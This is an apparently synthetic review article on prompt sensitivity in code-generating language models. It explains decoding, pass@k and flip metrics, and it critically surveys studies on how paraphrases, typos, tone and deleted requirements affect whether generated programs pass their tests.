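# Prompt Sensitivity and Over-Literal Reading of Instructions in Code-Generating Language Models

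## How a request becomes code, and how sensitivity is measured

Code-generating language models take a description in ordinary language and return source code, which may be a function, a script or a set of edits to an existing project. Two people who want the same thing rarely ask for it in the same words, and the model may give one of them a working program and the other a broken one. Researchers use the term prompt sensitivity for how much a model's output changes when someone rewords the prompt without changing what it asks. A related problem is literal reading, where the model does only what the words of an instruction state, even though the purpose is plain. Intent here means what the person wants the code to achieve, whether or not the prompt states it.

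The prompt is all the text the model receives before it answers, including the user's request, standing instructions and any code it is shown. For tools that complete code inside an editor, *Piloting Copilot and Codex* (Döderlein, Khelladi et al., 2022) counts the task description, the function signature (the function's name and its arguments) and the existing code around the cursor as parts of the prompt. So renaming a function changes the prompt, just as rewriting the request does.

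### One token at a time

A model builds a program out of tokens, which are short pieces of text: a word, part of a word, a bracket, a run of spaces. At each step, as Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pass@k*, describe it, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens it has already produced. It picks one, adds it to the end and repeats. For a prompt *x* and a program with tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₘ, the probability of the whole program is the product of the steps:

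$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} P(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

Every factor in that product depends on the prompt. The model converts each token of the prompt into numbers and calculates the probabilities from all of them, so replacing "sort" with "arrange" changes the probabilities slightly. The change is usually too small to matter, but it can affect which token is chosen when two are almost equally probable.

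Suppose the model has written the start of a sort command and must now name the field to sort by. Only two tokens are in the running: `last_name`, with a raw score of 2.0, and `full_name`, with 1.8. A setting called temperature, *T*, governs how the scores *z* become probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At a temperature of 1, `last_name` has a probability of 55% and `full_name` 45%. At 0.1, the probabilities are 88% and 12%. As the temperature nears zero, the probability of the leading token approaches 100%, and by convention "temperature 0" means that the model always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. At any higher temperature, the model picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the same prompt can produce a different program each time.

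Suppose a rewording swaps the two scores. At temperature 1, the chance of `last_name` drops from 55% to 45%, too small a change to notice in a handful of runs. Under greedy decoding, it drops from 100% to 0%. Greedy decoding suppresses the randomness between runs, but it can turn a slight shift in probability into a different token. Every later step takes the new token as input, so the rest of the program may change too. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) use the term top margin for the gap between the best and second-best answers to a multiple-choice question. The smaller the gap, the less it takes to swap the top two options.

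According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, the company's programming interface rejects any non-default temperature for Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5, so users of those models cannot request greedy decoding. Claude Opus 5 also produces "thinking" tokens by default before its visible answer. Those tokens come from the same step-by-step process, so the wording of a request can also affect the program indirectly, by changing the reasoning that precedes it.

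### Three changes to one request

Take a small job for a company that keeps a list of its customers:

> Sort the customer records by last name. If two customers share a last name, put the one who joined earlier first.

A paraphrase might be "Put the customer records in order of surname. Customers with the same surname go by joining date, earliest first." The same programs are correct for both versions. If the model succeeds with one version and fails with the other, the cause is either the wording or chance.

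Deleting the second sentence of the original, by contrast, leaves only "Sort the customer records by last name," which doesn't specify how to order customers who share a last name. A program could leave them in their existing order or sort them by first name, and either would satisfy the prompt. If the tests still check for ordering by joining date, many of these programs will fail. Such a prompt is under-specified, meaning that it omits a requirement that someone will use to judge the finished program. Even an excellent human programmer would have to guess or ask for clarification.

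The wording of an instruction can conflict with its purpose. Suppose the deleted sentence is restored and the prompt also says, "Use Python's default string order, so that reception can look callers up alphabetically." Python's default order places all capital letters before all lower-case ones, so a customer entered as "adams" is listed after "Zhang", where no receptionist will look. The prompt contains both the instruction and the reason for it, but the two require different programs. A model can follow the wording, serve the purpose by ignoring capitals, or point out the conflict and ask. Which of these a test counts as correct depends on what its writer had in mind.

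Experiments do not always separate these changes cleanly. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (Akli, Cordy and colleagues, 2026) treats removing one explicit requirement, such as an ordering rule, as a separate operation from "lexical vagueness", which replaces precise terms with broader ones and is meant to keep every explicit constraint. But a broader term can carry less information. If "last name" becomes "name", the prompt no longer specifies which name. Deleting a requirement, meanwhile, can leave its information in place. If the rule about ties is deleted but a sample output still shows two customers called Garcia in order of joining, a careful reader can still work out the rule. Edits should therefore be compared by what a reader could recover from each version of the prompt, whatever the experiment calls them.

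### Pass@1 and pass@k

Researchers usually check whether a program is correct by running it against tests, each of which supplies an input and checks the result. The most common score is pass@1, the share of tasks for which the model's first program passes all the tests. It fits the case of a developer who takes the first suggestion.

Pass@k is more forgiving. It gives the probability that at least one of *k* programs for a task passes. Generating exactly *k* programs and looking for a success gives an unstable estimate, so Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, generate a larger number *n*, count the *c* programs that pass, and compute

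$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{tasks}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction is the chance that *k* programs drawn without replacement from the *n* all fail, and 𝔼 denotes the average over tasks. Suppose a model writes 10 programs for the customer task and 3 of them pass. Then pass@1 is 1 − 7/10, or 0.30. For pass@5, there are 252 ways to choose five programs from the ten and 21 ways to choose five from the seven failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, about 0.92. Chen and colleagues show that the simpler estimate 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵, which gives 0.83, is biased.

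The *n* must count separate programs. Jiang and colleagues warn against using the number of tests instead. A single program that passes 4 of 10 tests would then score 0.976 on pass@5, even though it is wrong.

A large *k* is a poor choice for measuring sensitivity. If a rewording cuts the chance of success on a task from 90% to 50%, pass@1 falls by 40 points, but pass@10 barely changes because ten tries with a 50% chance each produce at least one success 99.9% of the time.

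### Flips

Pass@1 has a blind spot of its own. It counts successes and ignores which tasks they came from. Imagine 100 tasks, each with an original prompt and a reworded one:

| | Reworded prompt passes | Reworded prompt fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original prompt passes | 48 | 12 |
| Original prompt fails | 12 | 28 |

The model passes 60 of 100 tasks with the original prompts and 60 with the reworded ones. Pass@1 is 60% both times, so reporting only that figure would suggest that wording had no effect. But the results of 24 tasks flipped, 12 from pass to fail and 12 from fail to pass. The change in pass@1 is the gains minus the losses (12 − 12 = 0), whereas the flip rate adds them (12 + 12 = 24 per hundred).

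A different rewording might break 14 tasks and repair 2, lowering pass@1 from 60% to 48% with only 16 flips. This second rewording changes pass@1 more than the first but flips fewer tasks. Someone choosing a model for its average quality will care about the drop in pass@1, while a developer with a single task, whose program worked yesterday, has reason to care about the flips.

Dutta and colleagues introduced the term "flips" in work on compressed models, which engineers have shrunk to run with less computing power. Akli and colleagues count flips for altered prompts. Neither count includes a program that was wrong before and is now wrong in a new way, so flips understate how much the output changes.

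### Similar code and correct code

One could skip the tests and compare the programs themselves. The trouble is that likeness and correctness come apart in both directions. Here is a correct answer to the original customer request:

```python
customers.sort(key=lambda c: c.joined)
customers.sort(key=lambda c: c.last_name)
```

It works because Python's sort keeps tied records in their existing order, so customers with the same last name stay ordered by joining date. Swapping the two lines barely changes the text, but the list is then sorted by joining date. The single line `customers.sort(key=lambda c: (c.last_name, c.joined))` has a different structure from the two-line version but gives the same list.

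Chen and colleagues reject scores that match generated code against a reference answer, such as BLEU, which measures overlapping runs of words, because too many different programs do the same thing. In *Code Roulette*, Paleyes, Sendyka and colleagues (2026) do measure similarity. Their score, TSED, compares the syntax trees of two programs (their grammatical structure) on a scale from 0, completely different, to 1, identical. They state that it does not measure correctness, but argue that a team has to review and maintain the code it gets, and that wildly different structures for the same request make this harder even when all the programs work. That seems right, but a fall in TSED is not evidence that any program broke.

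### Benchmarks, agents and instruction files

Researchers take their tasks from shared collections called benchmarks. Chen and colleagues released HumanEval, which has 164 hand-written Python problems, each with a function signature, a short description and tests (7.7 on average). *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) gathers problems from programming contests and grades programs with tests the model does not see. It records each problem's release date, so testers can use only problems newer than a model's training data.

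SWE-bench Verified is closer to ordinary software work. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes 500 reports of real problems in open-source Python projects, selected with the help of professional developers. The model gets the report and the project's code, and must edit the code so that hidden tests for the repair pass and the tests for everything else still pass. OpenAI no longer reports scores on it because some tests reject correct repairs and models were trained on some of the solutions, according to its article *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

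A task of that kind calls for a coding agent, a language model that uses tools to read files, edit code and run tests over many steps. Claude Code and Codex are examples. The agent issues a command, receives the output and chooses the next command, repeating this until it judges the task complete or runs out of budget. Each output is added to the text the model uses to compute its next tokens. A single word in the request may therefore affect which file the agent opens first, and the contents of that file then affect everything the agent does afterward.

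At the start of every session, many agents also load an instruction file, which contains standing instructions for the project. Claude Code looks for a file named CLAUDE.md, while several other agents use AGENTS.md, a format that more than 60,000 open-source projects have adopted, according to the AGENTS.md website. Typical entries give the command that runs the tests or ask for single quotes instead of double. The files are plain text and have no required fields. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* explains that Claude Code delivers the contents as a user message and treats them as context, so nothing forces the model to comply. For developers who need a guarantee, it recommends hooks, which are commands that run at fixed moments regardless of what the model does. Prompt sensitivity therefore includes sensitivity to the instruction file, which the user may have written months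 ago.

### Why one run per wording is not enough

Suppose a model solves a task half the time, whatever the wording. If an experimenter runs the original prompt once and a paraphrase once, the results will disagree half the time. In general, if the chance of passing is *p* under both prompts and the runs are independent, the chance of a spurious flip is 2*p*(1 − *p*). This is 18% even when the model passes 90% of the time, so submitting the identical prompt twice for each of 100 such tasks would produce about 18 flips.

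Chance variation between runs affects pass@1 and flip counts differently. In pass@1, accidental gains and losses tend to cancel over many tasks, so a large benchmark with one run per prompt can still give a fair estimate of the average effect. Chance can only add to the number of flips, so a flip count needs a baseline from repeated runs of the unaltered prompt, which *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of compressed models, calls a noise floor. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) applies the same check to multiple-choice questions, comparing disagreement after reordering the options with disagreement after asking the same question again. For code, Paleyes and colleagues generate several programs from the original prompt and use them as the reference for programs from altered prompts.

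*An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (2023) found that greedy decoding (temperature 0), which should give the same output every time, reduces variation but does not eliminate it. The cause is not settled. Possible causes include floating-point rounding and the way some models route text through different parts of the network. *Studying How Configurations Impact Code Generation in LLMs* (2025) therefore advises submitting a prompt more than once even at low temperatures. Akli and colleagues run each prompt only once at temperature 0 and treat the result as repeatable.

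The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect. If the original customer request passes in 7 of 10 runs and the paraphrase in 4 of 10, Fisher's exact test shows that a gap at least this large would occur more than a third of the time even if both prompts had the same true pass rate. The same proportions over 100 runs per prompt would leave little doubt that the prompts differ. Running an agent that many times is expensive, because one attempt can involve dozens of commands.

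An experimenter who finds a reliable difference between two prompts still can't tell whether the particular words mattered or whether almost any edit, even an extra space, would have changed a close choice between two tokens. To distinguish these explanations, the experimenter has to run several paraphrases of the same request, each multiple times.

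## The same task in other words: typos, synonyms and paraphrases

When researchers reword a programming task without changing its meaning, a model's average pass@1 usually falls by a few points, but the result for a single task can change from right to wrong. It is harder to tell how much of that change comes from the wording, because several of the best-known experiments did not rerun the original prompt.

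### Copilot and its contemporaries, 2022 to 2024

In 2022 Döderlein and colleagues gave GitHub Copilot, an assistant that completes code in an editor, a HumanEval problem in which the program must return the biggest even number in the range between two positive numbers. Copilot's program returned the smallest one. Copilot got it right when they added "Write a quick algorithm to solve this problem" to the end of the description, but got it wrong again when they kept that sentence and removed the worked examples.

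The trick is not worth copying, because across all of HumanEval the same sentence cut Copilot's pass@1 from 31.1% to 21.95%. For Codex, the OpenAI model family on which Copilot ran, pass@1 fell from 22.44% to 17.38%. The Codex figures are based on 100 programs per problem, so chance explains very little of that drop. Copilot wrote only one program per problem, and its drop amounts to 15 of 164 problems. The added sentence may also carry information, which Döderlein and colleagues did not intend, since a model could read "quick" as a request for speed.

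Other edits had opposite effects on the two systems. Naming one of the researchers as the author at the top of the file lowered Copilot's pass@1 to 17.68% and raised Codex's to 24.05%. Temperature mattered more than any of these edits. With the original prompts, lowering Codex's temperature from 1.0 to 0.2 raised its pass@1 to 38.8%.

*ReCode* (2023) turned such anecdotes into a benchmark. It applies more than 30 transformations to HumanEval and to MBPP, a collection of basic Python problems, altering descriptions, function and variable names, and the layout and syntax of any code in the prompt. It measures worst-case performance, counting a task as solved only if the model solves it under every random variant of a transformation. The CodeGen models were more robust than InCoder and GPT-J, and changes to code syntax reduced performance the most.

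Also in 2023, Mastropaolo, Pascarella and colleagues had Copilot write 892 Java methods from their original descriptions and again from paraphrases (*On the Robustness of Code Generation Techniques*). Copilot's suggestions differed in about 46% of cases, and the researchers reported that paraphrasing raised or lowered correctness by up to 28%. Some of the suggestions might also have changed if Copilot had been given the original description twice.

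Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *NLPerturbator*, listed 25 kinds of prompt variation and asked 52 people who had used language models to write code whether each occurs in practice. The most common answer was yes for 18 of them, including extra spaces, keyboard typos, synonyms and rephrased sentences. The respondents mostly rejected randomly scrambled letters, which earlier robustness tests had used. Chen and colleagues then applied the 18 kinds and three combinations of them to HumanEval and 427 MBPP problems, corrected unnatural results by hand, and had six open models write 15 programs per prompt.

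The largest drop they report, 21.2%, is a relative one and comes from one model, one benchmark and one kind of change: InCoder fell from 19.7% to 15.6% on MBPP when the instruction became a question ("Can you write...?"). Over all variations and all six models, pass@1 went from 31.8% to 30.9% on HumanEval and from 47.1% to 46.2% on MBPP. (The table in the paper lists much lower averages for synonyms, 18.3% and 27.7%, but these are slips. The scores in the same columns average 31.2% and 46.3%.)

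Chen and colleagues print individual failures that seem more serious than a loss of under one point would suggest. When the word "it" appeared twice in a row in the prompt, StarCoder's program stopped ignoring the difference between capital and small letters. When the request became a question, WizardCoder's program swapped True and False. But each example compares one program from each prompt, sampled at a temperature of 0.2, and they did not run the original prompts a second time, so the differences could be due to random sampling.

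### Code that looks different and code that fails

Paleyes and colleagues did include a rerun. They sent each prompt five times, at temperature 0, to GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, and compared the syntax trees of the resulting programs. Then they altered a growing share of the prompt. To make typos, they replaced characters with their neighbours on the keyboard. They took synonyms from WordNet, a database of English word meanings, and used a language model to write the paraphrases.

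Identical prompts produced programs with a similarity of about 0.9 for Gemini and GPT-4o mini, and less for the other two models. Typos lowered similarity to about 0.3 when 60% of the characters were wrong, a level at which a human could not have read the prompt either. With synonyms, similarity dropped sharply at the lowest replacement rate and then declined slowly, ending just below 0.5 for GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku and never falling below 0.6 for Gemini. Paraphrases produced much the same pattern. One would expect this pattern if almost any edit can change a close choice between two tokens and further edits have little additional effect.

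How much the code changed depended heavily on the kind of task. It changed least on well-known exercises from LeetCode, a website for practising interview questions, which the models had probably seen in training. On 20 LeetCode problems from March 2025, similarity fell below 0.5 only after half the prompt had changed. On 22 open-ended tasks that Paleyes and colleagues wrote, it fell below 0.5 after 10% had changed. However, identical prompts produced code with a similarity of only about 0.7 on these tasks, so more than half of the apparent instability was present without any change to the prompt.

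None of this shows whether the programs worked. *Benchmarking and Revisiting Code Generation Assessment* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested that by applying ten kinds of change to HumanEval, producing 12,834 altered prompts. Five open models wrote ten programs for each prompt at a temperature of 0.8. Some changes could be made only to some problems, so their average scores are hard to compare with the original score. The table gives pass@1 for the two strongest models on rewordings that covered all or nearly all of the benchmark.

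| Change to the prompt | DeepSeek (6.7B) | Llama 3.1 (8B) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 67.99% | 57.56% |
| Typos in the function name | 67.24% | 57.40% |
| Typos in variable names | 68.87% | 58.52% |
| Typos in the description | 65.41% | 57.49% |
| Synonyms in the description | 65.24% | 57.56% |
| Paraphrased description | 60.13% | 54.12% |

The score for the original prompts is based on 1,640 programs, so chance could shift it by about a point. Most of the differences are no larger than that. But paraphrasing lowered DeepSeek's score by nearly 8 points and Llama's by more than 3. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and was told to keep the meaning. If it left out some details, part of the drop is due to missing information.

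Paleyes and colleagues found typos the most disruptive change, while Wang and colleagues found paraphrases worse. I see no conflict, because Wang and colleagues introduced only a few typos and Paleyes and colleagues altered up to every character. I am more suspicious of the synonyms in both experiments, because both teams took them from WordNet, as Chen and colleagues had done. When Chen and colleagues inspected their own automatic substitutions, one of which changed "odd" numbers to "queer" numbers, only 21.3% on HumanEval and 41.2% on MBPP looked natural.

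Not all of the ten changes are rewordings. Two add or remove worked examples, and one has GPT-4o improve the description after seeing the examples. Wang and colleagues open with a case in which adding "avoid the empty string" to a description raised the number of correct programs from 3 in 10 to 6 in 10. That addition states a requirement, so it is more than a rewording, and ten programs per prompt are too few to rule out chance.

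They conclude that existing benchmarks misjudge models, and they lean on two new scores for which a rerun of the original prompt would have been essential. Mutation Bias counts the correct programs out of ten for an altered prompt, *c*ₚ, subtracts the count for the original prompt, *c*₀, drops the sign and averages over all altered prompts *D*:

$$\text{MB} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{p \in D} |c_p - c_0|$$

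Because the differences are averaged without their signs, chance differences can't cancel out. If a model solves a task half the time whatever the wording, two batches of ten programs will differ by 1.8 correct programs on average, or 18 percentage points. If it solves the task 90% of the time, they will differ by 10 points. The reported averages, which make sense only as percentage points, run from 2.8 for InCoder to 12.8 for DeepSeek, so chance could account for a good part of them. Chance could also explain the finding that better models fluctuate more, since InCoder solves fewer than 8% of the tasks and a model's results can't fluctuate on a task it never solves.

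The other score keeps the best result among all variants of a prompt. It usually beats the score for the original, but so would the best result from ten copies of the original. For the task with even odds, the best of ten batches of ten programs averages 74%. As a check, removing all the examples yields just one variant per task, and in the paper's table the "best" score for that case is identical to the ordinary one, at 56.34% for DeepSeek.

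### Frustrated, calm or confident

Developers also differ in tone. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Stability in Code LLMs*, had a DeepSeek model rewrite each HumanEval problem 90 times in the voices of programmers with different moods, such as frustrated, calm, tired or excited, and personalities ranging from "junior explorer" to "senior architect". The rewrites came in three strengths (0.1, 0.2 and 0.3) and kept the function signature unchanged. Fourteen open models wrote 16 programs per prompt at a temperature of 0.2.

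To score stability, Ma and colleagues begin with the share of programs that pass, weighting each program by the probability the model gave it. They take the absolute difference between the original prompt's score and each variant's, average the differences, and subtract the result from 1. Averaged over all problems, this gives a value ℰ for each strength of rewriting. A final score, AUC-E, combines the three:

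$$\text{AUC-E} = \tfrac{1}{9}\left(\mathcal{E}(0.1) + 4\,\mathcal{E}(0.2) + \mathcal{E}(0.3)\right)$$

The paper describes AUC-E as a scale from 0 to 1, but the weights add up to six ninths, so a perfectly stable model scores only 0.67. The top result, 0.646 for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, is therefore close to the maximum. A high score doesn't show that a model solves tasks well, because a model that fails every task under every wording would also score 0.67. The smallest models were stable but had low pass rates. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B had the highest pass@1 of the fourteen models (82%) and the lowest stability.

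The correlation between performance and stability was −0.43, but with only 14 models, the confidence interval runs from −0.88 to 0.25. Ma and colleagues call the two "decoupled" because the correlation was not statistically significant. That term is too strong, since the interval includes strong negative correlations.

It is also unclear whether tone caused the changes in results. The average change in a task's pass rate was 7.8 points for light rewriting, 8.2 for moderate and 7.8 for heavy. If expressing frustration or confidence caused the changes, heavier rewriting should have produced larger ones. The flat pattern fits better with chance, or with a model that reacts to almost any edit. When a model has an even chance of solving a task, a pass rate measured from 16 samples of the original prompt will be off by about 10 points on average through chance alone. The error is smaller for most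 tasks because their odds are less even, but the two explanations can't be separated without rerunning the original prompts.

### Whether rankings survive

Someone who uses a benchmark to choose between models may not care if every score drops by two points. What matters is whether the order changes. Pan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Code LLM Benchmarks Under Semantic Mutation*, wrote 99 alternatives to the standard prompt template for each of eight benchmark tasks, changing such things as headings, separators and turns of phrase, and ranked ten open models under each template. They measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's *W*. For *m* templates and *n* models, where *R*ᵢ is the sum of the ranks of model *i* and *R̄* is the mean of those sums,

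$$W = \frac{12\sum_{i=1}^{n}(R_i - \bar{R})^2}{m^2(n^3 - n)}$$

A value of 1 means that every template puts the models in the same order, and 0 means no agreement at all.

On seven of the eight tasks, *W* lay between 0.83 and 0.94. On defect detection, it was only 0.30. There the model chooses between two answers, and accuracy in the examples that Pan and colleagues print ranges from 42% to 58%, which is so close to chance that the ranking of models is bound to be unstable. Agreement was also weaker among closely related models. For the three sizes of CodeLlama, it fell to 0.61 and 0.49 on two of the test-writing tasks. So changing the template rarely reverses a large gap between models but can reverse a small one.

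The eight tasks cover predicting what a program will do, writing tests and finding defects, but none asks for a program from a description. For program writing, the averages reported by Wang and colleagues support the same conclusion, since their five models rank in the same order with altered prompts as with the originals.

Unlike others, Pan and colleagues also repeated their experiment on one task (predicting a program's output), five times at each of five temperatures. The template had a statistically significant effect for all ten models beyond the variation between repeats, although temperature had a larger effect for every model. Among these studies, this is the best evidence that wording matters beyond chance.

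Some of their other figures are weaker evidence than they appear. By their definition, a result is "substantial" if the standard template's score is more than one standard deviation from the mean of all 100 templates, which happened in 24% of cases. If scores follow a bell curve, a template picked at random would be that far from the mean about 32% of the time.

The search for a generally good template found almost nothing. Changing "Your test method should begin with" to "Initiate your test method with" contributed to a drop from 78% to 46% for one CodeLlama model, while a Mistral model rose from 50% to 55%. For two models, the ten best templates overlapped little more than two random sets of ten would. In a smaller trial with GPT-4o mini, the best of nine alternatives improved on the standard template by at most 1.2% on six of the eight tasks. A developer who finds a template that works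 well for one model therefore has little reason to expect it to work well for another.

*Turbulence* (Honarvar, van der Wilk and Donaldson, 2023) varies the parameters of a question instead of its wording. A question template might ask for the sum of the even numbers between two positions in a list, and the benchmark fills in many different pairs of positions. The paper tested five models from OpenAI, Cohere and Meta and found cases in which a model solved almost every version of a question but failed for particular values. Strictly speaking, this is not prompt sensitivity, because new values make a new task. But a model that can solve the problem for positions 3 to 8 and not for 4 to 9 has not fully learned the general method, and rewording the question might not reveal that.

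The experiments by Paleyes, Wang, Ma, Pan and their respective colleagues all used models from early 2025 or before, most of them small. These models are well behind the current frontier, so the percentages should not be applied to the systems of late 2026. Work that tries to make use of prompt sensitivity includes a somewhat newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

### Rewriting a prompt until the program passes

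Akli, Akli and colleagues (2026), in *From Failing to Passing*, search for harmless edits to a task description that reliably repair a program instead of breaking it. Each of their rewriting rules consists of a pattern to find in the text, a small change to make and any exceptions. One rule turns mathematical notation into plain English, so that "1 ≤ n ≤ 10⁵" becomes "n is at least 1 and at most 100000". Rules may restate, reorder or spell out what the description already defines, but may not add facts.

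The search begins with six handwritten rules and runs for ten generations. In each generation it does the following:

1. It picks a parent from the rule sets that no other set beats on at least one validation problem.
2. GPT-4o mini rewrites a batch of problems according to the parent's rules, and the target model writes programs from the new text.
3. GPT-5 mini revises the rules after seeing which problems they repaired and which they broke. Alternatively, the search deletes a rule at random or merges two sets.
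4. A revised set survives only if it solves more of 40 fresh problems than its parent did. Merged sets skip this test.

The winner is the set that does best on 100 problems held back for the purpose.

The repair procedure, DualFix, starts when a program fails its tests. GPT-4o mini rewrites the problem using the error message, which includes the input and output of the first failing test, and the target model tries again. If that program also fails, GPT-4o mini applies the evolved rules to the original problem text, and the target model tries once more. For comparison, "Self-Fix" shows the model its own failing program and the error and asks for a correction. The table gives the number of repaired failures on 300 problems each from LiveCodeBench and APPS, another collection of programming problems.

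| Model and benchmark | Failures | Self-Fix | Rules alone | DualFix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, LiveCodeBench | 194 | 9 | 23 | 39 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, APPS | 268 | 6 | 22 | 31 |
| Codestral-22B, LiveCodeBench | 190 | 15 | 41 | 49 |
| Codestral-22B, APPS | 253 | 15 | 35 | 44 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, LiveCodeBench | 72 | 20 | 26 | 32 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, APPS | 108 | 22 | 30 | 33 |

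For the two older models, DualFix repairs roughly three to five times as many failures as Self-Fix. For Claude Haiku 4.5, which used the rules evolved for Codestral, the ratio is about one and a half. DualFix also gets two attempts where Self-Fix gets one, so it is fairer to compare Self-Fix with the rules alone. The rules still do better than Self-Fix in every row, but only by 26 to 20 and 30 to 22 on the newest model.

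It is unclear whether the rules deserve the credit. Self-Fix tells the model to preserve the structure of its failed program unless the algorithm is fundamentally wrong, while a rewritten prompt lets it start over. The experiment has no arm in which the model retries the original prompt at a higher temperature or with an arbitrary edit. The table's totals are weak evidence that such an arm would have repaired a fair number of failures. On LiveCodeBench, rewriting in light of the error repaired 21 of Haiku's failures and the rules repaired 26, yet the two together repaired only 32. If the runs are repeatable, either kind of rewriting could repair 15 of the 21. Some of those 15 tasks may have needed only a different description rather than a better one.

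Some evidence supports the rules' content. Four of the rules, including the one about mathematical notation, emerged in all four searches, and a search that began with no rules rediscovered the notation rule. However, the rules from that search improved results only on the training problems, not on the test problems, so the handwritten rules evidently contributed a good deal.

### Comparing what the candidates do

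DualFix needs at least one test to detect a failed program. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents DiffCodeGen, a method that needs no tests. It collects several candidate programs for one request and picks among them by running them. It can obtain the candidates by sampling the same prompt repeatedly, by tracking several high-probability token sequences at once (beam search), or by rewording the prompt in 18 ways. The rewordings include synonyms, shuffled sentences, a greeting, a joke and a remark about the weather.

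Next, a fuzzer, a tool that generates inputs automatically, runs one of the candidates to find inputs that reach parts of its code not yet executed. DiffCodeGen feeds these inputs to all the candidates, records the outputs and sorts the programs into two clusters by behaviour. It returns the program closest to the others in the larger cluster. This selection requires no further calls to the model.

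In the customer list example, suppose that seven of ten candidates sort customers with the same last name by when they joined, and three leave them in their original order. Any input that lists a newer customer named Garcia before an older one separates the two groups, and DiffCodeGen returns one of the seven. If seven candidates had overlooked the rule about ties, it would have returned a wrong program in the same way.

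He and colleagues report that DiffCodeGen outperformed the baselines for all four models they tested. On LiveCodeBench, it took a fifth of the time of earlier selection methods on locally run models and about 5% of the time on models reached over the internet, with around 4% of the input tokens.

Rewording could work better than repeated sampling here. If a phrase leads a model to the same misreading nearly every time, more samples of the same prompt will only enlarge the wrong cluster, whereas a different phrase may avoid the misreading. But not all 18 edits keep the task the same. One adds requirements for efficiency and edge-case handling, another adds requirements for scalability and documentation, and a third suggests that the request has several interpretations. A candidate generated from one of those prompts may behave differently because the task has changed.

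## Deleting one requirement from a programming task

On short tasks, deleting a requirement lowers scores more than synonyms or typos do, as expected, since a program can satisfy an under-specified prompt and still fail the tests. On long contest problems, deletion hardly changes the average score, and models solve some problems they got wrong with the full prompt.

### Incomplete, ambiguous and contradictory descriptions

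In *When Prompts Go Wrong*, Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to write three flawed versions of the tasks in HumanEval and MBPP. An incomplete version omits something essential, an ambiguous one allows several readings, and a contradictory one makes incompatible demands. Five researchers reviewed the rewritten tasks, judged 85% natural and 93% to contain the intended flaw, and corrected the rest by hand. Seven models then wrote programs from these tasks with greedy decoding.

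Averaged over the seven models, pass@1 on HumanEval fell by 22 points for incomplete descriptions, 27 for ambiguous ones and 61 for contradictory ones. On MBPP the drops were 18, 17 and 25 points. GPT-4 scored 73.8% on the original HumanEval, 45.1% with incomplete descriptions, 34.8% with ambiguous ones and 6.7% with contradictory ones.

The figure for contradictory tasks is a weak measure of skill. One MBPP task asks for the first duplicate in an array, and its contradictory version adds "return last one", but the tests still expect the first. A model that follows the added instruction fails, and so does a model that points out the conflict instead of writing code.

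The incomplete versions vary widely in how much they leave out. One HumanEval problem is to count the distinct characters in a string "regardless of case", and dropping those three words leaves two reasonable readings. But an MBPP task to find the *n* smallest items in a dataset was reduced to "get items from a dataset", from which nobody could recover the original task. Some HumanEval versions also lost the function signature and the worked examples. "Concatenate list of strings into a single string" describes the same behaviour as the original but omits the function name that the tests use. Larbi and colleagues classified 3,114 runtime errors from the larger models, and 2,573 were type errors, which Python raises when, for instance, a test passes the wrong number of arguments. But 22% of those type errors came from the original descriptions, so lost signatures can explain only some of them.

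### One deletion at a time

Akli and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the earlier experiment, made smaller and more uniform changes. They used GPT-5-mini to write three altered versions of each HumanEval problem and each of 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems. One omits a single requirement, such as a numeric bound or how to handle an edge case. Another uses vaguer words, including less informative function and argument names. The third has typos, damaged brackets and irregular spacing.

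A few HumanEval descriptions were too short to alter in every way, which left 3,651 altered prompts, 487 from HumanEval and 3,164 from LiveCodeBench. Another model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, checked all of them and passed nearly all the vague and noisy prompts. It classified 89% of the HumanEval deletions and 85% of the LiveCodeBench deletions as removing exactly one requirement and changing nothing else, so roughly 160 LiveCodeBench deletions failed this check. Only 61% of the LiveCodeBench deletions read like something a developer might write. Three researchers rated a sample of 100 prompts and agreed with the model on 97% of the compliance ratings and 86% of the naturalness ratings.

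Eight open models with 6.7 to 34 billion parameters, plus GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, wrote one program per prompt with greedy decoding. *Defective Task Descriptions in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Akli, Cordy and colleagues, 2026) reports the same experiment with MBPP added. The table shows the paper's scores averaged over the ten models.

| | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
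| Pass@1, original prompts | 73.1% | 45.6% | 24.4% |
| One requirement deleted | −11.8 points | −7.9 | −0.9 |
| Vaguer vocabulary | −7.1 | −2.4 | −0.2 |
| Formatting noise | −1.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 |

Larbi and colleagues also tested four of the open models. In their experiment, the models' scores fell by about 20 points on incomplete HumanEval descriptions, compared with 11 here. A larger drop would be expected if the earlier edits removed more.

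Larger models were not more robust to deletion on HumanEval. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 solved about 96% of the original problems, and each scored 9.7 points lower when a requirement was deleted. Typos can still do more harm than omissions when the model is weak enough. *Prompt robustness in code generation* (Yu, 2026) found this for the small model CodeT5+ on 200 MBPP tasks.

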